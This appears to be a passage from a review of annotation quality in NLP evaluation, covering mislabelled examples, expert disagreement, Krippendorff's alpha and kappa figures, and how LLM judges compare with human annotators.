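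Rechecking every label is expensive, so researchers often recheck only those that disagree with a model's output. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used an LLM-based process to flag 344 of 1,749 fact-checking examples as possibly mislabelled or ambiguous. Five of its authors checked these and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous.

These are 6.7% and 9.1% of the full set. Both figures could be too low, since nobody rechecked the other 1,405 examples. They could also be too high, because the authors were assessing an automatic verifier's reasoning, and a persuasive argument may have influenced them.

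A model's disagreement with a human label is more credible when the model is highly confident. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, over two thirds of the labels that models judged wrong with more than 95% confidence were human errors. This result covers only the cases where the models were most certain, so it doesn't show that models label better than people in general.

Experts overlook errors too. *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, compared several ways of collecting labels and merged the errors they found. Freelancers who checked summaries in small pieces found only two thirds of the merged errors. Showing annotators a model's suggestions found the most errors, but some weren't real, because the suggestions strongly influenced the annotators. The paper recommends combining several methods and then having experts review the results.

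### When disagreement is reasonable

Some disagreements about labels have no right answer. For example, one summary said that, according to a columnist, Hillary Clinton needed to convince voters of her authenticity, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed this as an error. The column discussed her strengths and challenges but didn't single out authenticity in those words. One careful reader might call the summary a fair paraphrase, while another might call it an unsupported claim.

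Experts can also disagree on apparently simple questions. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), their agreement on whether a claim was stated had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.53, below the 0.80 minimum the researchers had set in advance for validating an LLM judge. The better of two LLM judges had an average kappa of 0.59 with the experts, compared with 0.48 between experts. The paper describes this as "alignment with a noisy panel", not as evidence that the judge is better than the experts.

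Researchers can handle reasonable disagreement by keeping every annotator's label. If three of five annotators reject a text, a majority vote gives the same result as if all five had rejected it. With the separate labels, a researcher can record the share who rejected it, 0.6, and compare that with the metric's estimated probability of an error. Chen and colleagues note that the SHROOM benchmarks make this possible by providing all five labels for each text. *Verifying the Verifiers* instead puts the ambiguous examples in a separate dataset, so they don't affect scores on the clear ones.

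Keeping all the labels doesn't show why people disagreed. Two dissenting votes out of five could mean that the text is ambiguous or that two people were careless. Researchers still have to read the text or ask the annotators for their reasons.

Clear definitions and good evidence can prevent many disagreements between annotators. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a hallucination-detection competition, two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to label responses from 17 models. Their instructions distinguished confident fabrications, which counted as hallucinations, from wrong responses that expressed uncertainty, which counted as ordinary errors. The kappas between the two annotators ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

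Rewriting the guidelines after people have finished labelling may not bring LLM judges closer to the human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the guidelines of three benchmarks without seeing the human labels. Five LLM judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with the annotators. The annotators had used the original guidelines, and the new wording could not show how they had interpreted the unclear parts.
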